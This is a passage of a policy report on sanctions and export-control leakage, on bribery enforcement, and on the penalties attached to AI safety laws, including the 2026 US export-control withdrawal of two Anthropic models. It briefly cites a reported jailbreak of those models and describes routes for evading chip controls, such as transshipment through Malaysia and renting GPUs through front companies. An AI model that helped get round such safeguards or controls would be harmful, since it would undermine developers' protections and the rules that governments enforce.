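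Much of the lending that moved may also have been lawful. The sanctions froze the assets of named people and organisations, while the data show only total lending to each country. Efing and colleagues suggest that a bank in Germany might stop lending to a whole country to avoid the paperwork, and leave the honest customers to an affiliate with cheaper checks. They also found that German parent banks tended to send more money to affiliates that had started doing business in sanctioned countries, which suggests that head offices took part in the shift. That result comes from only six years of data and does not show whether the loans were legal.

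### Arms makers

Illegal arms sales do not appear in bank reports, so the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara looked for signs of them in share prices. *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2010) studies sudden events that made a conflict better or worse in a country under an arms embargo. If a weapons company obeys the embargo, worse fighting should lower its share price or leave it unchanged, since the embargo will probably last longer and delay legal sales. If the company is selling illegally, worse fighting means more customers, and investors who know or suspect this will bid the shares up.

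DellaVigna and La Ferrara found no significant share-price reaction across all the companies. But prices reacted strongly, in the direction expected if firms were selling illegally, for companies headquartered in countries where illegal sales were likely to bring light legal penalties and little reputational damage. They identified these countries using measures of corruption and of openness about the arms trade. UN embargoes bind every member state, so for those embargoes the difference probably came from enforcement.

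This evidence is less direct than the German lending data. Investors may have been wrong about what the companies were doing. Some companies may have sold lawfully to neighbouring governments that were rearming because of the war, and that trade could be more common among firms in the more corrupt countries. The study also compares different companies, so it cannot show that any firm moved its sales to avoid punishment.

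### Deposits in offshore centres

Targets of sanctions can also move their money. *Bypassing Sanctions* (Langenmayr, Tovmasyan and Vosseler, 2025) compares bank deposits held in ten tax havens by residents of sanctioned countries and residents of other countries between 1996 and 2015. After the United States imposed sanctions on individuals, deposits in the havens from their country rose by about 18%, mostly in the quarters just after the sanctions. In a separate case study, deposits from Russia rose by about 15% after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, compared with a weighted combination of countries that faced no sanctions.

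Broad financial sanctions had the opposite effect. When the United States targeted a whole economy, deposits in the havens fell by about 30%, perhaps because people had to bring their money home. So leakage depends on what the sanctions cover as well as who enforces them.

American sanctions on an individual normally bind only American banks. If European governments have not adopted them, a French bank can legally open an account for that person, so much of this money probably went to places where the rule did not apply. The figures also cover deposits by everyone in the sanctioned country, including people who had broken no rule but feared they would be sanctioned next. But they miss some of the sanctioned people's money, because a deposit held through a shell company is counted under the country where the company is registered.

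Langenmayr and colleagues also looked for sanctioned individuals in the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. They found few, but most of those, or their relatives or associates, had set up offshore structures years before the sanctions. A person who already has an offshore structure for another purpose, such as evading tax, can use it as soon as sanctions begin, with very little effort or expense.

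### AI servers through Malaysia

A server that goes from Malaysia to China should appear twice in official statistics, once as a Malaysian export and once as a Chinese import. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

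Smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler in Malaysia has to hide the shipment from officials there by giving a false description or destination. The importer in China has less reason to lie, because selling the chips there is legal. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is over a quarter of Epoch AI's middle estimate of all smuggling to China.

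Legitimate trade can also leave gaps in mirror data, however. Customs offices usually record where imports were made and where exports are going next. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can therefore count as a Malaysian product in China and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia. The two countries may also classify the same machine differently, and customs categories for servers include ordinary machines without AI chips. Import values normally include freight and insurance, but that would explain only a few percent. These problems could account for part of the $3.2 billion, but the trade figures alone cannot show how much.

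On 30 November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

For much of this period, Malaysia had no such rule to enforce. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) pointed out that in June 2025 the country's strategic trade law did not list Nvidia-powered servers as controlled goods, so sending one on to China could break American law without breaking Malaysian law. Later that year, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips.

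Malaysian customs have since caught some shipments. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they seized 72 server units worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million), declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second interception, in October. Together, the two shipments equal less than 2% of the average annual trade gap in 2024–25. This comparison is crude because the permits may have reduced the traffic by 2026, but it gives no sign that a Malaysian smuggler was likely to be caught.

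### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies could also use the chips without bringing them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives. The drives held about 4.8 petabytes of data for training an AI model on rented Nvidia servers, and the engineers planned to take the finished models back to China. In a simple case of leakage, the company had reportedly moved its rental to a Malaysian entity after Singapore tightened its controls.

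American law made it much harder for a Chinese company to buy advanced chips than to rent them. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to send such chips to any company headquartered in China, even for a data centre in another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Malaysian company that owned the chips could generally rent time on them to a Chinese customer. Epoch AI therefore left such rentals out of its smuggling estimates.

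BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips, whatever the destination, if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

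According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, and BIS adds up the chips in data centres that operate as one system. The rule also covers later changes of use, such as when an owner who bought chips for local customers starts renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

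BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted companies with American headquarters. Covering several countries at once makes sense when a company has already moved from Singapore to Malaysia, although it could still move to a country the rule doesn't cover.

Not everyone who built or rented a data centre in Malaysia was avoiding American export controls. The Diplomat attributes the country's data-centre boom to low costs, favourable investment policies and regional demand. Many Chinese customers rented there when it was lawful, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes contestable claims about the legal status of some earlier arrangements. Even lawful rentals gave Chinese developers computing power that the controls were meant to deny them.

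The new rule also has weaknesses. It depends on what the exporter knows, so a Chinese company could escape it by renting through a local front company, much as the Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly hid where its servers were going. A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and apparently stay below the threshold at all of them. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well enough for running a finished model for customers.

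## What has made weak enforcers enforce?

Weak enforcers have mostly started to enforce when their weakness began to harm them. Other governments have prosecuted their firms, published embarrassing reports on these countries or warned banks about dealing with them. The European Union has also set minimum penalties in a law common to its members, though it is too early to judge the results. Most of the good evidence is about foreign bribery, because several researchers have found ways to measure what firms do there.

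### Prosecuting another country's firms

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law of 1977, forbids companies from bribing foreign officials to win business. It also requires companies with securities registered in the United States to keep accurate books. Many foreign companies have shares traded in New York, so American authorities can punish a German company listed there for bribes it paid in Nigeria. A state's punishment of conduct or firms outside its territory is called extraterritorial enforcement.

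For decades the United States rarely brought bribery cases against foreign companies. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Policeman for the World*, counted four such cases before 2005 and 97 from then until 2017. By 2012, nine of the ten largest settlements involved foreign companies, including Siemens and Daimler.

Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether these cases led the companies' own governments to act. They followed countries over time and compared those where the United States had intervened with those where it had not. With other factors held constant, the odds of a country bringing its first foreign-bribery case were twenty times higher if the United States had intervened there, according to a passage quoted by Farrell (2012) in *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law*.

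A change in odds overstates the change in probability. If a country had a 2% chance of bringing its first case in a given year, odds twenty times as high would raise that chance to 29%. A 20% chance would rise to 83%, about four times as high.

A government has several reasons to bring its own case after an American one. If it does nothing, it looks negligent for ignoring the evidence from the American investigation, and the penalties go to the United States. In 2014 the French engineering company Alstom agreed to pay the United States $772 million for bribery. Two years later France created a new kind of corporate settlement, and when Airbus settled bribery cases with three countries for €3.6 billion in 2020, France collected about €2.1 billion.

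American prosecutors may also pick countries that were ready to act anyway. Christensen and colleagues found that foreign agencies had helped in 53 of the 101 cases against non-American firms, and that about two-thirds of these agencies were in the company's home country. *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* reports that American penalties are larger when the parent company's home country has stronger anti-bribery institutions and a cooperation agreement with American regulators. A country with capable prosecutors may attract American cases and start its own at about the same time, so the twentyfold figure probably overstates what American pressure achieved.

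Christensen and colleagues also found that after 2005, foreign companies with an American share listing or a reported American business cut their capital spending in highly corrupt countries by about 16% more than companies outside American jurisdiction. Buyers subject to the law spent about 43 more days checking takeover targets in such countries. Companies already operating there reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. These figures don't measure bribery itself, and a company can stop investing in a country without having bribed anyone there.

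Investment in highly corrupt countries fell by a similar amount whether or not the investor's home country enforced its bribery law. American enforcement thus seems to have influenced firms whose own governments did little. This is good for compliance, but it could also let those governments leave enforcement to the United States.

The method works best on firms with investments in America. Crippa (2023), in *Global Firms and Global Sheriffs*, collected cases in which non-American companies faced bribery allegations, nearly all of which the United States could in principle have pursued. The United States investigated about 38% of the companies. The probability of investigation was about 0.33 for a company without American investments and 0.61 for one with them. Crippa argues that investment exposes a company to American public opinion, which gives it a reason to cooperate and hand over evidence.

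According to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, enforcement by several countries at once can also discourage firms from reporting themselves or settling in one country, since doing so may expose them to punishment in others. Prosecutors can reduce this problem by coordinating their cases and crediting each other's fines.

### The American pause

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening foreign-bribery investigations for 180 days, on the grounds that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. The department resumed in June under narrower guidelines, which favour cases where the bribery involved drug cartels or cost American companies business. A system that depends on one country to enforce it can weaken suddenly because of that country's domestic politics.

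Other countries partly stepped in. In March 2025 Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce of prosecutors. British and Swiss firms had faced more American cases than firms from any other foreign country except Germany, so American pressure may have helped build the enforcement capacity that remained. It is still unknown whether these countries' cases will replace the American ones.

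Worries about competition also explain why the United States once enforced its own anti-bribery law weakly. Brewster (2020) describes how it held back while seeking a treaty that would bind its competitors. American authorities brought fewer than two cases a year until 2004 and more than twenty a year afterwards. By then most rich countries had signed the treaty, though Christensen and colleagues also credit new settlement tools, stricter accounting rules and a court ruling that widened the definition of a bribe.

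### Peer review

That treaty is the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Countries signed the convention in 1997, and the 46 that now belong to it must each punish their own firms for bribing officials abroad.

Some countries, such as Germany, do not hold companies criminally liable, so the convention allows them to use non-criminal penalties if these are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The aim, according to the official commentary reprinted in Pieth (2014), is "functional equivalence", not uniform laws. These penalties can be large. Munich authorities collected about €600 million from Siemens for bribery in 2007 and 2008 without convicting the company, while the United States collected $800 million.

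The OECD cannot punish a member that ignores the convention. Instead, members review each other in phases. Phase 1 checked whether each country had passed suitable laws, and Phase 2 checked how it applied them. In Phase 3, which began in 2010, reviewers visited each country and examined whether it was punishing firms. The country under review cannot block the report. Reviewers complained, for example, that Australia had prosecuted only one of 28 cases referred to its federal police.

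Members' enforcement increased from 259 foreign-bribery cases in 2005 to 2009 to 641 in 2010 to 2014, according to *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026). But a few countries brought most of the cases. The OECD's secretary-general acknowledged in 2013 that more than half of the members had done little or nothing.

In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky (2017) used an annual survey of businesses in Vietnam to find out whether firms paid fewer bribes. Firms that fear prosecution at home have good reason to lie about bribes, so the researchers did not ask about them directly. Half of the foreign firms, chosen at random, saw a list of three harmless things a company might do to get a business licence, such as hiring a law firm. The other half saw the same list plus a fourth item, paying an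 informal charge. Each firm reported only how many it had done.

Firms given the short list reported 1.63 activities on average, and firms given the long list reported 1.88. The difference implies that about 25% had paid a bribe, although nobody can tell which ones.

Jensen and Malesky then compared firms that entered Vietnam between 2005 and 2009 with firms that entered after Phase 3 began. The table shows the summed estimates from their model, which controls for firm size, ownership, location and industry.

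| Firm's home country | Change in share of firms paying bribes |
|---|---|
| Not a member | +14 points |
| Member that had not acted against foreign bribery | About 0 |
| Member that had investigated or punished foreign bribery | −8 points |

Jensen and Malesky conclude that reputation stops bribery from growing but only enforcement reduces it. Bribery among firms from enforcing countries fell by about eight points from the earlier period. Jensen and Malesky describe this fall as 22.5 points, but that figure is relative to firms from non-members.

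The evidence that enforcement did more than reputation is also weaker than it looks. The two groups of members differ by about nine points, and the standard error of each group's estimate is about as large. Firms from enforcing countries had bribed more to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

The survey missed bribes paid through a consultant or law firm, because hiring one was among the harmless items on both lists. Some of the measured fall in bribery may therefore reflect firms switching to intermediaries.

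### Did bribery move to other firms?

The rise in bribery among non-members' firms could be another form of leakage, in which the forbidden business passes to a competitor instead of moving abroad. In *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) model how this could happen. When a member's firm stops bribing for a contract or leaves the market, a rival from outside the convention has a better chance of winning and so has more reason to offer a bribe.

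The Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery* summarises the research as showing that increased bribery by firms from non-member countries offset the reduction by firms from member countries. The overall effect differs between the raw survey data and the model with controls. About 59% of foreign investors in Vietnam came from member countries. In the raw data, bribery fell by eight percentage points among members and rose by about six among other firms, so overall bribery fell by about two points. In the model, it fell by about five points among members and rose by 14 among other firms, so overall bribery rose by about three points.

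Corruption in Vietnam may also have been rising for other reasons after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2007. In that case, the convention restrained its members' firms without causing other firms to bribe more.

Crippa and colleagues looked for the same pattern worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019 and used only the 658 that first came to light outside the firm's home country. Otherwise, a country that investigated its own firms thoroughly would have looked more corrupt than one that ignored them.

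Where members' firms faced little competition from firms not yet subject to Phase 3, entering Phase 3 reduced their bribery by about 100% of the other firms' average. Where competition was strongest, the estimated effect was 286% of that average. Crippa and colleagues attribute the difference to the other firms bribing more. This assumes members' firms cut their own bribery by the same amount everywhere, but they may have cut it more in competitive markets. The percentages also look large because the average is only 0.0007 cases a year per country pair.

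They found no similar effect when countries entered Phase 2. The reviews seem to have changed firms' behaviour only once reviewers concentrated on enforcement.

### Blacklists and market pressure

The FATF, whose standards also cover terrorist financing, can influence even countries that never joined it. Since 2010 it has published a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses, and a "black list" of the worst cases. The FATF imposes no fines, but banks treat the lists as a warning and may check payments from a listed country more closely, charge more or stop doing business there.

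In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse compared how quickly countries on and off the FATF's lists criminalized terrorist financing to its standard. Listed countries did so sooner, particularly if they were closely tied to international markets, as one would expect if the pressure came from banks and investors.

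However, the FATF lists countries because their laws are weak and gives each a plan for improving them, so part of the effect may come from the plan and the technical help that goes with it. Morse's main outcome was whether a country passed a law, which may not lead to prosecutions.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national income. The pressure is uneven, though, since German banks' affiliates in some of the places that the FATF had blacklisted increased their lending to sanctioned countries. It also has little effect on governments that are already cut off, such as Iran and North Korea, which have been on the black list for years. Large countries have some political protection, too. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not listed it, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

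### A floor under penalties

EU member states apply the same sanctions, but each punishes breaches under its own law. When the European Commission proposed a common standard in 2022, the maximum prison sentence for a breach ranged from two to twelve years, depending on the country. The maximum fine for a company ranged from €133,000 to €37.5 million, and some countries treated breaches only as administrative offences.

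Directive 2024/1226, adopted in April 2024, requires every member state except Denmark to make serious, intentional breaches of EU sanctions a crime. Breaches involving trade in military or dual-use goods must be crimes even when the offender was only seriously negligent. For the gravest offences by individuals, the maximum prison term must be at least five years. For most offences by companies, the maximum fine must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. Countries whose law does not hold companies criminally liable can impose the fines through administrative law, much as the OECD convention allows.

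Each country can choose between the percentage and the fixed amount, so maximum fines can differ widely. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €2.5 billion in one member state and €40 million in another. The percentage allows the larger fine for any company with a turnover above €800 million. The GDPR avoids this gap by applying whichever amount is higher.

The directive also does little to raise the chance of punishment. It obliges member states to give investigators adequate resources and to collect statistics, but it cannot make a prosecutor open a case. The 2008 directive on environmental crime is a discouraging precedent. The Commission concluded in 2020 that few investigations had succeeded and that penalties were often too low to deter. The 2008 directive had left the size of penalties to member states, a weakness the sanctions directive partly corrects.

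Member states had until 20 May 2025 to change their laws, and that July the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 18 of them for missing the deadline. Germany amended its law only in early 2026.

Late 2026 is too early to look for the directive's effect on convictions. New criminal laws do not apply to past conduct, so the stricter rules cover only breaches committed after each country adopted them, and sanctions investigations usually take years. Some countries already imposed long sentences under their old laws. In July 2024 a court in Stuttgart sentenced a businessman to six years and nine months for supplying electronics for Russian military drones. Researchers will therefore need to compare countries that had strict laws before the directive with those that did not.

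### Sovereignty and blocking statutes

A country may object that foreign prosecutors have no right to judge what its firms do in a third country. Leibold (2015) argues that the American government's broad reading of its bribery law may conflict with international law. American prosecutors have claimed jurisdiction because a company paid in dollars or sent an email through an American server. Members of the OECD convention have weaker grounds to object, because they have agreed that foreign bribery is a crime and promised to help each other investigate it.

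Critics also accuse the United States of using prosecutions to help its own companies. Christensen and colleagues note that enforcement may have helped American companies to compete, since investment in highly corrupt countries fell at least as much among firms from other OECD countries as among American firms. That does not show that prosecutors meant to favour American companies, but the accusation is more plausible since the 2025 guidelines, which direct prosecutors to consider whether American companies lost business because of bribery.

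Some governments respond with blocking statutes, laws that forbid firms from obeying foreign rules or handing evidence to foreign authorities. The EU adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it in 2018 to cover the restored sanctions on Iran. China introduced blocking rules in 2021.

When two laws conflict, a firm will tend to obey the one with the higher expected penalty. France's blocking statute carries a fine of €18,000 for an individual, while BNP Paribas paid the United States billions of dollars. This helps explain why European banks left Iran despite the EU's instructions. China's rules may work better on companies that earn much of their revenue there, which have more to lose by offending Beijing.

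A government may protect its firms more by withholding evidence than by forbidding them to comply with foreign rules. A 2018 Chinese law bars companies and individuals from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official permission. American bribery cases often rely on company records that foreign agencies help obtain, so a government that refuses to share them can stop a case without fining anyone.

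### Laws that stay on paper

A government under pressure can pass a law and then do little to enforce it. Countries on the US watch list for human trafficking are more likely to make trafficking a crime, but Jensen and Malesky note that nobody knows whether such lists reduce trafficking.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow an FATF standard requiring them to find out who the real owner will be. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in over 180 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens, which had been under the most pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in the rich countries that had applied it, such as the United States. Pressure therefore appears to have had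 some effect on practice.

Governments can also use a new law for their own purposes. In 2020 Turkey passed a law it presented as a response to the FATF's criticism, but the law also gave the interior ministry wide powers over charities and campaign groups. Human rights organisations objected that the government could use these powers against its critics. Reviewers who check only whether a law exists would count the Turkish law as progress.

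### The burden on poorer countries

Punishing firms for bribery can hurt the countries where they would have invested. After American enforcement increased, direct investment from OECD countries in highly corrupt countries fell by about 2.9%, and investors from other countries did not make up the difference. In a separate paper, Crippa argues that anti-bribery rules deter investment where corruption is extreme, but can help firms where it is moderate by giving them a credible reason to refuse to pay bribes.

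Blacklisting can do similar harm. A grey-listed country's banks may lose foreign partners, and families who depend on money sent from abroad may pay more to receive it, although they have no influence over financial regulation. Poor countries also have fewer trained investigators and less money to fix the problems that put them on the list.

In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria for choosing which countries to review for possible listing, to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial centres. It expected the change to roughly halve the number of the poorest countries it reviews.

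## What penalties do AI safety rules carry today?

Most AI safety rules in force in December 2026 carry penalties too small to matter to a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). The main exception is the EU, which can fine such a company 3% of its worldwide turnover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and South Korea's is about $20,000. Yet in June 2026 the American government made a leading developer withdraw two models without fining it, and the strongest bills now before Congress rely more on the power to stop a model than on fines.

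### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission. Under Article 99, national authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned use of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

The Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of those models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever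 is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. A provider that withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation risks the same fine. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These powers began on 2 August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments to the Act kept those dates but postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There appear to have been no Article 101 fines in the first four months.

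The EU AI Act has a single enforcer, so developers cannot choose their regulator as companies can under the GDPR. It has no criminal penalties, and its fines fall on companies, though member states may add their own rules for individuals.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Brookings, developers must also publish a report on each new model before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

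The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law creates no criminal offence and lets nobody else sue, apart from whistleblowers who suffer retaliation.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill only requires developers to explain in their frameworks whether and how they assess and limit risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sets no particular standard for the frameworks. A developer that makes detailed promises therefore risks more liability than one that makes vague ones.

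In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. No enforcement action appears to have followed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers cut them in negotiations with the governor. Illinois lawmakers passed a comparable bill, SB 315, in 2026.

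### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won, but only for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative, or defying an order to correct or stop a violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore cannot be fined unless it defies such an order. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act's one criminal penalty, up to three years in prison, applies to people who leak secrets learned while carrying out official duties under it.

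China's main instrument is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* of 2023. Before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules mainly cover the content the service generates. They exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, including those used only internally, where some dangers could first appear.

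China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI set no fines of their own, although an early draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Regulators instead penalize providers under other laws or issue warnings, and they can suspend the service. The Cybersecurity Law, whose stricter penalties took effect in January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious failures. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, but only for misuse of personal data. Both laws let regulators fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan, and courts can impose prison sentences if the conduct is also a crime.

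Chinese regulators use these powers. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, under data and security laws, and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. In a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots. Many were small services, so the campaign is evidence that regulators enforce registration, but weaker evidence that they would confront a leading developer over safety.

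### What the maximum means to a large developer

The table applies each maximum penalty to a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, roughly the rate Anthropic reported in April 2026. It assumes the conduct counts as a single violation.

| Law | Maximum fine | For a developer with $30 billion in revenue | Enforcer | Penalties for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $900 million | European Commission | None in the Act |
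| EU AI Act, banned uses | 7% of turnover or €35 million | $2.1 billion | National authorities | Left to member states |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | State attorney general | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million | State attorney general | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 30 million won | $20,000 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Prison for leaking official secrets only |
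| China, Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan | $1.4 million | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Fines up to 1 million yuan |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | $1.5 billion | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Fines up to 1 million yuan; management bans |

This developer earns $1 million about every 18 minutes. If it spent $1 billion on training a model, California's maximum penalty would add 0.1% to the cost, and the European maximum would add 90%.

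Suppose skipping some safety tests lets the developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million. By the expected-penalty inequality, the European fine deters this if the chance of punishment is above about 11%. Even if punishment were certain, the Californian fine could deter it only if the attorney general could show at least 100 separate violations.

Small fines make more sense for the duty to publish. If writing a proper report costs $300,000, a $1 million fine deters a developer from skipping it when the chance of punishment exceeds 30%. Anyone can see whether the report is on the company's website, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the company ran the tests it describes.

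### How Washington withdrew two models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the order set up a voluntary framework under which the government may review a model for up to 30 days. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Under export control law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones. On 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations,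 and both models were available again by 1 July.

Anthropic paid no fine, and nobody had to prove that it had broken a rule, but withdrawing the two models was still costly. If they had brought in a third of a $30 billion annual revenue, 19 days without them would have cost about $520 million in sales, more than 500 times California's maximum fine. Disobeying the order would also have risked the ordinary export control penalties, so obeying was clearly cheaper.

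The action probably influenced other developers too. According to Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI complied but objected to this becoming normal practice. It had just seen a competitor lose two products, so it had good reason to treat a request as binding.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. It reported that the government had apparently acted on a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, without a formal test or an agreed threshold for danger. Because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive. Arbitrary penalties weaken deterrence as well as being unfair, because developers have less reason to be careful if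 they might lose their models anyway.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes the framework as de facto licensing, and notes that the public does not know which models it covers or whether developers may share them with foreign governments. Companies with access to it may know more, but a new developer could hardly plan to comply.

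This method also depends on the company keeping control of its model. Anthropic could switch off access because the models ran on computers it controlled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A withdrawal order issued after publication comes too late to cut off access.

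### The FRONTIER Act

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Its July text, which Trahan has since revised, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its transparency and audit rules, with each day counting as a new violation (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). For the developer with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum daily fine is about 1.2% of a day's revenue. A violation would have to last nearly two and a half years before the total fine matched the European maximum.

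The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines these developers as having more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months and have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk. This should make violations more likely to be discovered. However, the developer chooses its verifier, and the bill shields the verifier from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe follows, so the verifier's main reason to be strict would be fear of losing its licence.

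The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. Either order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day. If the suspended model earned a third of the company's $30 billion annual revenue, it would bring in about $27 million a day. At a 50% profit margin, the company would make nearly $14 million a day before the fine by ignoring the order, so the civil fine alone might not deter it. But anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to ten years. None of the existing laws in the table threatens a developer's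 executives with prison simply for breaching its AI safety duties, although managers seem to fear personal penalties more than corporate ones.

The July text would also have made these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would have ruled out another withdrawal like Anthropic's on those grounds, though perhaps not on other national security grounds.

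### Approval, resident evaluators and liability

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to verify safety. An approval rule is easy to enforce against a public release, because a regulator only has to notice that an unapproved model is on sale, but much harder to enforce against a company that uses a powerful model only internally.

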